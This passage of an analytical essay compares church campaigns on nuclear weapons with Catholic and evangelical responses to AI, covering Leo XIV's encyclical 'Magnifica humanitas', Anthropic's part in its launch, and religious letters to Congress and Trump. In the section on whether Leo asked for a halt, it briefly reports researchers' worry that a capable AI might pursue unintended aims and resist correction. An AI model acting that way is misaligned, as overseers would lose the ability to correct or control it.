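### Popes against possession

The Vatican meanwhile became less tolerant of nuclear deterrence. John Paul II had accepted it in 1982 as a step towards disarmament, but the nuclear powers kept their arsenals after the Cold War ended. In 2006, Benedict XVI called reliance on nuclear weapons "baneful" and "completely fallacious" (Hansen, 2013).

In September 2017, under Pope Francis, the Holy See signed and ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing nuclear weapons as well as using or threatening to use them. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it. That November, Francis told a disarmament conference at the Vatican that nuclear weapons' "very possession" should be firmly condemned. This left much less room for the American bishops' middle position of 1983. Catholic officials who wanted to keep the deterrent while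 negotiating would have trouble citing the pope for support, though they could still cite the bishops' letter.

The American bishops continued to make smaller requests. With the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), they asked the leaders of the armed services committees to support extending New START, which was due to expire in February 2021. In *NAE, Catholic Bishops Support New START*, the association credited the treaty with only modest reductions. The United States and Russia extended it for five years.

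Leo XIV has kept Francis's position on nuclear weapons. In August 2025 he marked the 80th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima with a message against nuclear arms, and four American bishops, including Cardinals Blase Cupich of Chicago and Robert McElroy of Washington, travelled to Japan for the commemorations. On February 4, 2026, Leo appealed to governments not to let New START lapse without a successor, but it expired the next day with none in place.

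In July Leo wrote in the foreword to a book that "it is not atomic weapons that generate peace, but disarmament". The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book* reported this as a call to replace deterrence with disarmament, while the New York Sun's headline for Hoffman (2026), *Pope Leo, His Church Splintered by Schism, Doubles Down on Anti-War Crusade*, presented it as another move in a campaign. Trump and Leo had by then quarrelled over Iran, so some Americans were probably judging the pope's views on nuclear weapons by which of the two men they preferred. Also in July, experts at a Vatican meeting on AI security signed a declaration on limits for both AI and nuclear arms, according to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026). Leo also called the arms race "an utterly treacherous trap for humanity"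 at a Wednesday audience, according to Spirit FM's *Pope Leo XIV*.

Neither party's leaders have taken up nuclear restraint. In Sojourners' *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once; Let’s Do It Again*, veterans of the 1980s campaign complained that leading Democrats and Republicans both supported a new nuclear build-up costing about $2 trillion over 30 years. Trump had said that a Russian offer to keep observing New START's limits for another year "sounds like a good idea", but he had also ordered new nuclear tests. Edward Markey and Dina Titus, the two legislators the article named as working to halt the arms race or ban testing, are both Democrats.

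The public is much less divided on limiting nuclear weapons. A YouGov poll found that 91% of Americans, and 89% of Trump voters, supported a cap on the American and Russian arsenals, according to NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?*. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear danger, helped commission the poll. This agreement gives politicians little reason to act if few people base their vote on the issue.

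### Did it help to ask for less?

Ratifying New START was a narrow request, and a third of the Republican senators who voted supported it. They could do so and still believe in deterrence, missile defence and new warheads, but nobody could hold those beliefs and agree with the Methodist bishops or Pope Francis. This might mean that churches win more support across party lines when they ask for less.

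But other narrow requests failed. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty, which covered only testing, in what Jeong called a highly partisan vote. In 2026 Leo asked for a successor to limits that both countries had already accepted and most Trump voters wanted to keep. Sweeping requests can also be popular, as the freeze was in the 1980s.

The president's party may matter more than the size of the request. In the previous decade the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for an arms treaty signed by George W. Bush, a Republican. Before the New START vote, Kerry said that "70 votes is yesterday's 95". *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) attributes the opposition to New START mainly to polarisation and electoral politics, and argues that Obama's decision to wait until after the midterm elections gave a few moderate Republicans political cover to support it.

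Asking for less also had a drawback. In 1983 the bishops wanted Americans to judge every new weapon by whether it made disarmament more likely. In 2010 their successors supported a treaty whose passage came with $85 billion for the nuclear arsenal, and they cited the spending in its favour.

These cases are too few and too different to settle the question. The Methodists and Francis were also trying to change consciences over decades, so Senate votes are a poor measure of their success. Their condemnations may have helped the narrower campaigns by making a modest treaty look moderate, but the record of the 2010 vote doesn't show whether any senator saw it that way.

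## What have the Vatican, Pope Leo XIV and the US bishops said about AI?

Catholic leaders have asked governments to regulate AI and to keep people responsible for what it does. Leo XIV did so in an encyclical and later in a speech to legislators. He also said AI must be "disarmed", which he presented as a call to govern the technology and build it for good ends. His requests leave governments far more discretion than the American bishops' 1983 requests about nuclear weapons.

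### From private talks to an encyclical

The Vatican began talking to technology companies about AI around 2016. According to Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026), early meetings in Rome, called the Minerva Dialogues, included Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had private audiences with Pope Francis. European business leaders had also approached Francis about the ethics of AI, and he asked Bishop Paul Tighe, an official in the Vatican's culture department, to follow up. Tighe became a kind of ambassador to the industry.

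In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM and other organisations. Signatories commit to six principles, including transparency and impartiality. The commitment is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. *Why the Vatican Invited Anthropic to the Pope's AI Encyclical Presentation* treats the call as the first major step in the Vatican's effort to deal directly with the industry instead of judging it from outside. In July 2024 leaders of several other religions signed the call in Hiroshima.

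Francis asked more of governments than the Rome Call asked of companies. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, he called for a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. That June he urged G7 leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The public can see whether a government has agreed to such requests.

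In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence. They argued that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not be mistaken for a form of it. They also discussed education, health care, work and war. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on Leo's encyclical, notes that the departments applied to AI the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that larger authorities should not take over what smaller ones can do well. The departments wanted several levels of society to share in decisions about regulation.

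Leo XIV chose his name partly with AI in mind. In May 2025, two days after his election, he told the cardinals that Leo XIII had responded to the first great industrial revolution with the encyclical *Rerum novarum* in 1891. Leo XIV said the Church now faced "another industrial revolution" and developments in AI. *Rerum novarum* defended workers' right to form associations and to earn enough to live on, but it also defended private property and rejected socialism. Because it did not fully side with either employers or socialists, it is a useful precedent for a church that wants both sides to listen.

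### What Leo argued in "Magnifica humanitas"

Leo signed his encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, and published it ten days later. As an encyclical, it has more authority than *Antiqua et nova*. It is mainly about AI, but Leo also surveyed many other crises that unchecked technology can make worse (McLellan, 2026, *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership*).

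Leo's argument starts from the idea that technology is never neutral. People decide what a system is for, which data it learns from and who has to live with its mistakes. A hiring program trained on a company's past decisions, for example, may keep rejecting the kinds of people the company used to reject, even if nobody intended it to. In his speech at the encyclical's launch (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026), Leo said he had heard troubling accounts of algorithms that use prejudiced data to keep people from health care, jobs and security.

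Leo also argued that AI tends to increase the power of those who are already powerful. He warned that "small but highly influential groups" can shape what people learn and buy, influence democratic processes and steer the economy to their own advantage (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He judged this by the "universal destination of goods", the Catholic teaching that God meant the world's goods for everyone. The teaching allows private property but attaches duties to it, so owning a powerful AI model does not entitle a company to use it however it likes.

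Leo concluded from this that AI must be "disarmed". He told the launch audience that he had chosen a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. He said the Church had long worked for nuclear disarmament because any great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. "In a similar sense", he said, AI had to be freed from ways of thinking that made it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He had used the verb figuratively before, asking journalists in May 2025 to "disarm words" as a way of helping to disarm the world.

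The comparison with nuclear disarmament is inexact because inspectors can count warheads and watch a country destroy them, but cannot do the same with ways of thinking. Leo also said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone, and that comparison is probably closer. Governments allow nuclear power stations but license and inspect them, and try to stop anyone from turning the fuel into bombs.

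In the encyclical and the launch speech, Leo addressed four subjects that matter for policy:

- On concentrated power, he argued for government regulation of AI companies. He also wanted the designers of AI systems to work with the people those systems affect, and rich countries to work with poor ones.
- On weapons, he said he had heard of increasingly autonomous systems that were "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". He insisted that nobody should separate decisions about technology from conscience and responsibility.
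- On work, he said that nobody should reduce a person to productivity or data, and that the digital transformation must leave no one at the margins.
- On truth, he warned that peace is at risk when technology weakens people's critical sense. He asked his listeners to "stay awake", borrowing the phrase from Saint Paul.

Leo's request for regulation was the only one addressed mainly to governments, and he did not tell the launch audience which rules he wanted. He mostly invited believers, and everyone else, to listen to one another and cooperate.

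### Did Leo ask for a halt?

When Leo presented the encyclical, he told his audience not to fear AI, and he did not ask anyone to stop developing it. "Disarming, however, is not enough. We must build," he said. He recalled the floods he had seen as a missionary in Peru in 2017 and the biblical story of Nehemiah, who gathered discouraged people to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem.

A supporter of a ban on superintelligence could reply that some systems would be too dangerous to disarm once they existed, so the only safe course is not to build them. That argument is compatible with Leo's principles, but he did not make it at the launch, and a campaigner who claimed his support for a ban would be overstating what he said. Campaigners could quote the American bishops more easily in 1983, because the bishops had asked for a halt to new nuclear weapons.

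At the launch, Leo spoke of technology beyond human control, referring to weapons. Many AI safety researchers have a broader worry that a very capable system might pursue aims its makers did not intend and resist correction. Leo accepted part of the reasoning behind that worry. Chris Olah, who spoke at the same event, credited him with observing in the encyclical that AI systems remain partly mysterious even to the people who train them. If developers do not fully understand a system, they have less reason to be confident that they can control it.

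In a passage on weapons, the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* had already noted that some AI researchers feared an "existential risk", in which the technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity itself. It said this danger demanded serious attention, but did not estimate its likelihood or propose stopping research because of it.

### An AI company at the launch

Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person. The Holy See Press Office's (2026) list of speakers began with Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who runs the Vatican's doctrine department, and Cardinal Michael Czerny, who runs its human development department. But much of the attention went to Olah, a 33-year-old atheist who co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, the dramatic launch in some ways overshadowed the document.

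The invitation followed months of contact. In October 2025 Olah was looking for Catholic voices on the ethics of AI, so a colleague introduced him by email to Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, and Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley, visited Anthropic in December. In January, the company named them and Tighe among the outside commenters on Claude's "constitution", which sets out how the model should behave.

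Religion News Service reported that about 15 Christian leaders met Anthropic's programmers in April. One suggestion was to offer Claude something like confession. Green said that a model trained on the internet might not learn that forgiveness is possible, because the internet contains so little of it.

Supporters saw the invitation as a sign of openness. A senior Vatican source told McLellan that it showed a wish to take a fuller part in debates about AI. In remarks republished in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*, Green said that Olah was "probably the right person" for the Vatican to choose from the industry. McGuire argued that people in the industry had asked for a partnership because their own work worried them, and that refusing would be "morally reprehensible". Camosy expected Olah's presence to give the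 encyclical credibility in Silicon Valley.

Others worried about "pope washing", in which a company uses a religious leader's good name to distract from its conduct. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, welcomed Anthropic's interest in ethics but called the unease about its presence at the event a "valid concern". He feared the event might seem to endorse building superintelligent AI as long as its makers could understand what it was thinking. He thought nobody yet knew how to control such systems.

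Both sides could find something to cite in Olah's speech. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), he said that every leading AI company, including his own, faced commercial and geopolitical pressures that could conflict with doing the right thing. He therefore wanted critics from outside the industry, and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He asked the Church to help answer three questions: how to share the gains from AI with poor countries, what human flourishing would look like in a world full of AI models, and what kind of thing the models are.

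This is strong testimony that good intentions inside the industry are not enough, because it comes from the co-founder of a company worth about $900 billion. But Olah did not ask for any particular law in the speech, and it is much easier for a company to welcome criticism than to accept a binding rule. Anthropic has supported AI regulation in other ways, such as giving $20 million to a political group that backed pro-regulation candidates in the 2026 midterm elections.

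That donation created a different problem for the Vatican. Anthropic was already at odds with the Trump administration. The military had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the government use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Camosy had organised a court brief in which Catholic scholars sided with the company. David Sacks, Trump's lead AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would benefit it, and of wanting "Woke AI". Republicans who agreed with him had reason to distrust the encyclical before reading it.

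The American bishops faced a similar difficulty when Robert McNamara and other men who had worked for Democratic presidents praised their draft on nuclear weapons. Unlike the Vatican, which chose Olah, the bishops did not choose their admirers. The 1983 committee also questioned officials who had managed the nuclear arsenal, which let it learn from them without appearing to endorse them. The Vatican could have heard Olah privately, as it had heard other executives for a decade, but it would have lost the attention he brought, including from engineers who might not otherwise read an encyclical.

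The launch did not exclude the administration. Brian Burch, the American ambassador to the Holy See, was in the audience.

### What they asked of lawmakers

The US bishops wrote to Congress about AI almost a year before the encyclical. In the USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), dated June 9, the chairmen of several committees wrote that AI offered both opportunities and challenges. They asked Congress to include in its response a regulatory framework "informed by ethical principles and reasonable policy considerations". They also quoted Leo's comment, made a few days after his election, that AI required "responsibility and discernment".

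A framework implies that Congress should pass rules and not leave the matter to companies. But almost any bill on AI has supporters who consider it ethical and reasonable. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the bishops took no position on it in their summary of the letter. The Senate removed the proposed ban from a budget bill in July.

On August 21, 2026, Leo addressed the International Catholic Legislators Network, a group that offers religious formation and expert teaching to Christians in public office. *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) reports that he asked the lawmakers to protect families and to establish oversight of AI so that it would serve the common good. Leo said the world needed "political authority guided by conscience and technological innovation directed by charity".

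Leo also told the legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). In the US, conservatives talk more about protecting the family and progressives more about colonialism. Combining the two gave members of each party a reason to listen, much as Bernardin had done by linking abortion to the arms race. But Bernardin's pairing was harder to accept because it meant that each party was wrong about something, whereas a legislator can oppose both colonialism and the erosion of family life without changing a vote.

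### The bishops of 1983 and the pope of 2026

The two texts differ in their authorship, their drafting and the precision of their demands:

| | *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) | *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | The Catholic bishops of one country | The pope, to Catholics everywhere and to others |
| How the text came about | Three drafts, televised debate and a vote of 238 to 9 | No public drafts or vote; Leo said he had listened to engineers, officials, parents and teachers |
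| What it asks for | No first use, a halt to new weapons, a complete test ban and deep cuts | Regulation of AI companies and use of AI for the common good |
| Whose policy it addresses | American and NATO nuclear policy, with quotations from Reagan's officials | Leo named no government's policy at the launch |

A pope has more authority than a national bishops' conference, and he is harder to accuse of campaigning in one country because he writes for the whole world. That accusation is easier to make against Leo than against other popes because he is American, and Americans may hear him as a fellow citizen commenting on their politics.

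By drafting his encyclical in private, Leo avoided the kind of quarrel the American bishops faced when they changed "halt" to "curb" and back again. A few days before its release, even Green, who had worked with both the Church and the industry, had not seen a copy. The White House had no draft to lobby against in public. But the American bishops could point out that a former Navy chaplain and a near-pacifist had both worked on their text, and that nearly all their colleagues had voted for it. Leo could only say that he had listened. He described the people he heard from only in broad terms, and readers could not check how he had weighed their advice.

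On May 21, four days before the launch, Trump postponed an executive order on AI regulation a few hours before he was due to sign it, after objections from technology executives and Sacks. Leo did not mention this in his speech. If he had, newspapers would have reported that the pope was criticising the president, and many Republicans would have heard little else about the speech.

### Why general language is easier to accept and easier to ignore

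People often agree on a goal but disagree about how to reach it. When Leo says that AI should serve the common good, listeners can take this as support for the policies they already prefer. They accept the statement easily because they don't have to give anything up, and they can sincerely believe they are following the pope without changing what they do.

Federal preemption is a good example. A politician who wants one national law on AI can say that the common good requires the same protection for everyone. One who wants the states to keep their own laws can cite subsidiarity. Both could quote Vatican documents without misrepresenting them. *Antiqua et nova* may favour the second politician slightly, because it calls for several levels of society to take part in regulation, but a national law with a role for the states would also fit that description.

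A specific request is easier to refuse than a general one, but the refusal is easier to see. When the American bishops rejected any first use of nuclear weapons, they clearly disagreed with NATO, and Reagan's officials had to play down the disagreement by stressing the parts of the bishops' letter they accepted. Officials don't have to do this when the call is for human dignity and responsible innovation.

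General language has the advantage of staying relevant longer. The American bishops' endnote on the MX and the Pershing II became dated when the missiles left service, while popes and politicians still cite *Rerum novarum* after 135 years. AI changes faster than missiles did, so an encyclical that named particular models or tests might be out of date within months. A pope could still ask for a rule that does not depend on the state of the technology, as Francis did when he urged a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

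In 1983 the American bishops put moral principles and specific requests in one letter on nuclear weapons. On AI, Pope Leo set out the principles in an encyclical, and the chairmen of the bishops' committees made the requests in a separate letter to Congress. A Catholic legislator can therefore praise the encyclical and disregard the chairmen's letter without openly contradicting Leo.

Leo has since spoken about AI in general terms. On December 2, 2026, he urged Nobel peace laureates meeting in Rome to help make AI "an instrument of peace", according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026). Joseph Gerson, co-president of the International Peace Bureau, had been more specific the day before, citing experts who put the risk that AI could destroy humanity at up to 20%. He also warned that nuclear powers' growing use of AI in military operations was making miscalculations that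 could lead to nuclear attacks more likely. The American bishops had raised a similar fear in 1983, when they asked whether computers might fail during a nuclear war.

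## What do American evangelicals say about AI, and to whom?

Most evangelical leaders who have spoken about AI welcome it as a tool and insist that people stay responsible for it. They differ more in whom they address. Some wrote to President Trump as his supporters and asked him to create an advisory council, which he does not appear to have done. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) joined Latter-day Saints, rabbis and others in asking the leaders of both parties in Congress to let states regulate AI.

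### What Southern Baptists have resolved

The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released an evangelical statement of principles on AI in April 2019. About 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). In 12 articles, they denied that the use of AI is morally neutral and condemned "manipulative and coercive" data collection. They also said people can never hand their moral responsibility to a machine, because God will judge people for what their tools do.

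David Brenner, a lawyer who helped found the group AI and Faith, called the statement "a pioneering move" but thought it weaker on practical issues than on theology. Tripp Parker, who worked on machine learning at Amazon, found it "anemic" on how sin might affect the people who build AI.

In June 2023 the convention's messengers passed a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They wanted to approach AI with hope "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". They said that human dignity must be central to any regulation and asked leaders in government, business and civic life to take "the utmost care" in building, using and regulating AI. An ERLC spokesperson told The Baptist Paper (*SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*, 2023) that no other national denomination had yet passed a definitive statement on AI ethics. Alford (2023)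 reported in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence* that the resolution would guide the convention's lobbyists as well as its church leaders. It gave the lobbyists little specific guidance, because the messengers accepted regulation in principle but did not ask for any particular rule.

The messengers ended by affirming that no technology could ever usurp God's power. Christians with the same faith in God's sovereignty have worried about nuclear war, so the affirmation doesn't imply that AI cannot destroy humanity, though a believer might read it that way and see less need for limits.

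Southern Baptist messengers adopted 11 resolutions in June 2026, none of them on AI policy (Baptist Message, *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions*, 2026). The closest one concerned church life "in a Digital Age". Its proposed text affirmed digital tools as aids to ministry but held that they cannot replace a congregation that meets in person, and it did not mention AI (Southern Baptist Convention, *Proposed Resolutions*, 2026). That same month, Southern Baptist leaders issued a statement to help pastors use AI in ministry (Waggoner, *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings*, 2026).

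Alabama Baptists' state convention adopted a resolution on AI in November (The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions*, 2026). The state mission board told believers that AI is a tool that does not supersede faith in God or the Bible (Yaffee, *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, 2026). Southern Baptist news coverage in 2026 dealt more with how churches should use AI than with how governments should control it.

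### The letter to "the AI President"

On May 21, 2025, two weeks after Leo's election, the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump an open letter. Moore ran a public relations firm and had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign. Rodriguez led the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and had spoken at Trump's 2017 inauguration, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

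Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, and Tim Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors, also signed. In 1983 Clay's predecessor Thomas Zimmerman said the Assemblies of God did not grow by taking up divisive issues, so either its leaders had become bolder or AI did not yet seem divisive. Fox News counted 18 names a week after publication. The list has since grown to 32 because other Christians could apply to sign through a web form. It now includes a Latter-day Saint, a retired Church of England vicar and a man who described himself as "Christian and father", but no officer of the NAE or the Southern Baptist Convention.

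The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) contains the full text. Moore and his colleagues called Trump "the AI President" and wrote that Divine Providence had made him the world's leader to guide AI. They described themselves as pro-science and in favour of economic prosperity. They wanted the AI revolution to speed up responsibly and the United States to win the race: "There is no alternative. We must win."

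But they did not think winning justified building every kind of AI. They supported the rapid development of powerful tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, and opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". This was a firmer limit than Leo set when he launched his encyclical a year later, because they named a kind of system that nobody should build.

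The limit can be read in two ways, however. The signatories may have opposed building any smarter-than-human machine because they believed nobody knows how to control one. Or they may have opposed only the uncontrollable ones, which would allow a company confident of its methods to go ahead. They also did not explain what the United States should do if it could win the race only by building such a machine.

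Moore described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist" in The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. He worried about weapons, lost jobs and uncontrollable machines, but also about frightening the public away from AI's benefits. As a warning, he said "bad, paranoid policy" had stopped nuclear power in the United States for 30 years. Leo has also compared AI with nuclear energy, but to argue that AI needs public control.

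The signatories mainly asked for a council to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. It would include people of faith, ethicists and others whose chief motive was not commercial. Moore wanted it to be non-partisan and independent of lobbyists. The request was modest, since a president can ignore an advisory council and the signatories were willing to let an existing body do the job.

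### What the White House did

Trump instead appointed a technology council that represents the commercial interests Moore had wanted other voices to balance. Its co-chairs are David Sacks and the science adviser Michael Kratsios, and its members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to *Trump advisory council draws Coinbase co-founder, tech leaders*.

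Trump's later statements suggest that he did not share the signatories' fear of uncontrollable machines. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies asked governments to agree on guardrails. Trump replied in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Munroe's *Hey, Evangelicals, You Did This!*, 2026). He opposed any slowdown, according to Aaron's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* (2026). At the end of the month, industry leaders met him at the White House and agreed to police themselves (CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI*, 2026).

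The evangelicals' flattery may have worked against their request for a council. They had told Trump that God put him in office to manage AI, and a president who believes that has less reason to want his judgment checked. Still, nothing shows that Trump got the idea from them.

### The letters to Congress

Other religious leaders wrote to Congress, and their requests were more specific.

| Date | Request | Who signed | Who did not |
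|---|---|---|---|
| June 23, 2025 | Drop the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill | The NAE, Latino evangelicals, Latter-day Saint women, an imam | Rabbis, Southern Baptist bodies, the Catholic bishops' conference |
| November 24, 2025 | Keep a similar ban out of the defence bill | The NAE, Latino evangelicals, Liberty Counsel, 19 rabbis, Latter-day Saints, individual Catholics, a Buddhist | Southern Baptist bodies, the Catholic bishops' conference |
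| April 17, 2026 | Require a person to approve any strike on a target chosen by AI | Jews, Latter-day Saints, Catholics, Buddhists | The NAE, Liberty Counsel, Southern Baptist bodies, the Catholic bishops' conference |

Moore and Rodriguez signed none of them. That does not prove they disagreed, because religious bodies often prefer to lobby alone. The chairmen of several Catholic bishops' committees had sent their own letter two weeks before the first of these. *Jesuits to Congress* (Desciak 2026) reports that the Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 about what the encyclical meant for AI policy.

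In the June 2025 letter, Logos & Sofia (2025), a coalition of faith leaders, argued that the people closest to a community often understand its needs best and that the country's founders wanted the federal government to share power with the states. They objected to a plan to withhold broadband money from states that kept their AI rules, calling it coercion. They supported a strong federal law as long as it did not replace state laws. The National Association of Evangelicals said it signed because AI can have unintended consequences even when people use it for good purposes, so the state and federal governments both have a role in protecting citizens.

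This argument was well suited to a divided Congress. Republicans could recognise its appeal to states' rights and its concern for protecting children from online predators, and Democrats could support protecting workers from opaque algorithms. The signatories also said they were not asking Congress to halt progress.

Word & Wisdom (2025), a coalition with many of the same members, reused most of that text in November. MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, reported 43 signatories. Nearly half were rabbis, so this was an interfaith letter with some evangelical signatories. The most notable signatory was Mat Staver, the founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal organisation, because a Republican senator would find it harder to dismiss him as a liberal than the others.

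Twenty religious leaders signed the April 2026 letter on AI weapons, according to Rocco in *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*. They addressed it to the Republican chairmen and senior Democrats of the armed services committees. In the text, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they ask for a law requiring a person to examine each target that an AI system recommends, confirm that the strike is lawful and authorise it. They allow exceptions for emergencies and for systems such as missile defence, where any delay is dangerous. Twelve of the 20 had also signed the November letter, but its best-known evangelical and conservative signatories, the NAE and Liberty Counsel, did not sign this one.

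Three months later two Democrats and a Republican, Tom Barrett of Michigan, introduced a bill to require human control over lethal strikes. The announcement by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (*Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026) does not show that the letter influenced them. The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the religious leaders had criticised as ill-defined in Pentagon policy. Putting the phrase into law would stop a defence secretary from changing it at will, but would not by itself make it clearer.

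The two groups of evangelicals found common ground on broad principles. In October 2025 Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the NAE's president, signed an interfaith statement in Rome that AI must remain under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. In the Wall Street Journal the following July, Kim wrote that he had signed because concern for human flourishing would not "emerge spontaneously" from the technology (Kim, 2026, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*). Moore could sign the Rome statement without opposing anything Trump was doing, but he could not have signed the letters about state laws without doing so.

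### How evangelicals received the encyclical

Evangelicals do not accept the pope's teaching authority, but several praised *Magnifica humanitas*. Russell Moore, who led the ERLC when it issued the 2019 statement, called the encyclical "a protest this Protestant can gladly join" in Christianity Today's *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*. He agreed with Leo that the greater danger is people becoming more like machines. But Russell Moore has criticised Trump since 2016, so his approval is weak evidence of how Trump's supporters would react.

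Robert Maginnis is a retired Army officer who works for the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobbying group. In The Washington Stand's *The Vatican Enters the AI War* (2026), he told evangelicals that dismissing the Vatican's encyclical as Catholic would be "a strategic mistake" because it would influence debates in Congress with or without them. He pointed out that Southern Baptists had reached the same conclusion about human dignity in 2023.

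Maginnis also adapted the encyclical to his own concerns. He applied Leo's warning about concentrated power first to Communist China's surveillance of its people and then to Western technology companies. This is a fair use of the principle, but it lets readers agree with the pope while thinking mainly of a foreign enemy.

Some Protestants agreed with Leo but stressed that their views did not depend on his. Christian Daily's *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning* (2026) rejected papal authority and recommended judging the text by scripture. A contributor to Mind Matters (2026) complained that Southern Baptists had said similar things in 2023 but "haven't had the audience that the Pope has". Newspapers around the world covered Leo's encyclical, while few people outside the churches noticed the Southern Baptist resolution.

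Theological critics were less welcoming of the encyclical. Vatican Files' *The Chart of Roman Catholic Humanism and Its Theological Problems* objected to it as an expression of Catholic humanism, but an evangelical can accept that criticism and still want AI regulation.

A different kind of praise may have done more to limit the encyclical's reach. *Pope Leo's evangelical encyclical*, a column in Baptist News Global, described Leo as the opposite of "American MAGA evangelicals" and welcomed his attack on the American idolatry of wealth and technology. A Trump supporter who first heard of the encyclical there could reasonably have taken it as an attack on people like her. Munroe's article on Trump's September post has the same problem. Munroe was alarmed that AI leaders saw a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, but he told evangelicals that their votes had caused this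 danger.

Evangelical enthusiasm for AI often has little to do with regulation. In WORLD's *Building hope in the age of AI*, a columnist praised tools that save small churches hours of work and wished for a "TheologianGPT" approved by a trusted Christian institution. He could want such tools and still support a ban on machines that nobody can control.

### Help from AI safety groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which hosts the letter to Trump, is a secular organisation that campaigns against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Perrigo reported that FLI representatives passed the letter to journalists. According to the institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, Moore launched the letter at a conference in Washington, where he and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, appeared on a panel moderated by an FLI staff member.

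Secular groups were involved in other religious efforts too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation, published the November and April letters. Brian Boyd, FLI's faith liaison, signed the April letter, as did Medlir Mema, who leads a Latter-day Saint project that FLI supports. Chris MacKenzie, a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, explained the appeal of religious allies in TIME's *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, saying that some members of Congress, "especially on the right, are really guided by their faith".

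A sceptic could conclude that AI safety campaigners are using pastors to reach Republicans who would not listen to the campaigners themselves. The wording of the letter to Trump supports this suspicion. Seven months earlier, Tegmark had urged attendees at a Vatican meeting to distinguish clearly between helpful AI tools and a "digital god" beyond human control, and Moore and Rodriguez made nearly the same distinction in the letter. The Southern Baptists' 2023 resolution, written without any evident help from FLI, did not mention losing control of AI.

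Evangelicals can reply that they were worrying about AI and human dignity in 2019, long before safety groups sought out pastors. The signatories of the letter to Trump also differed from FLI in an important way, because they wanted America to win the AI race, which FLI blames for putting profit ahead of everyone else's interests. In September 2025 Tegmark took part in a Vatican workshop that asked Pope Leo to support a ban on superintelligence, which goes further than anything Moore requested.

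The concern about dignity is clearly the evangelicals' own, but the warning about uncontrollable machines probably came from AI researchers, some of whom the signatories cited. Borrowing the warning does not make it insincere. The Catholic bishops learned about missile targeting from defence officials, and people did not doubt their sincerity because of it.

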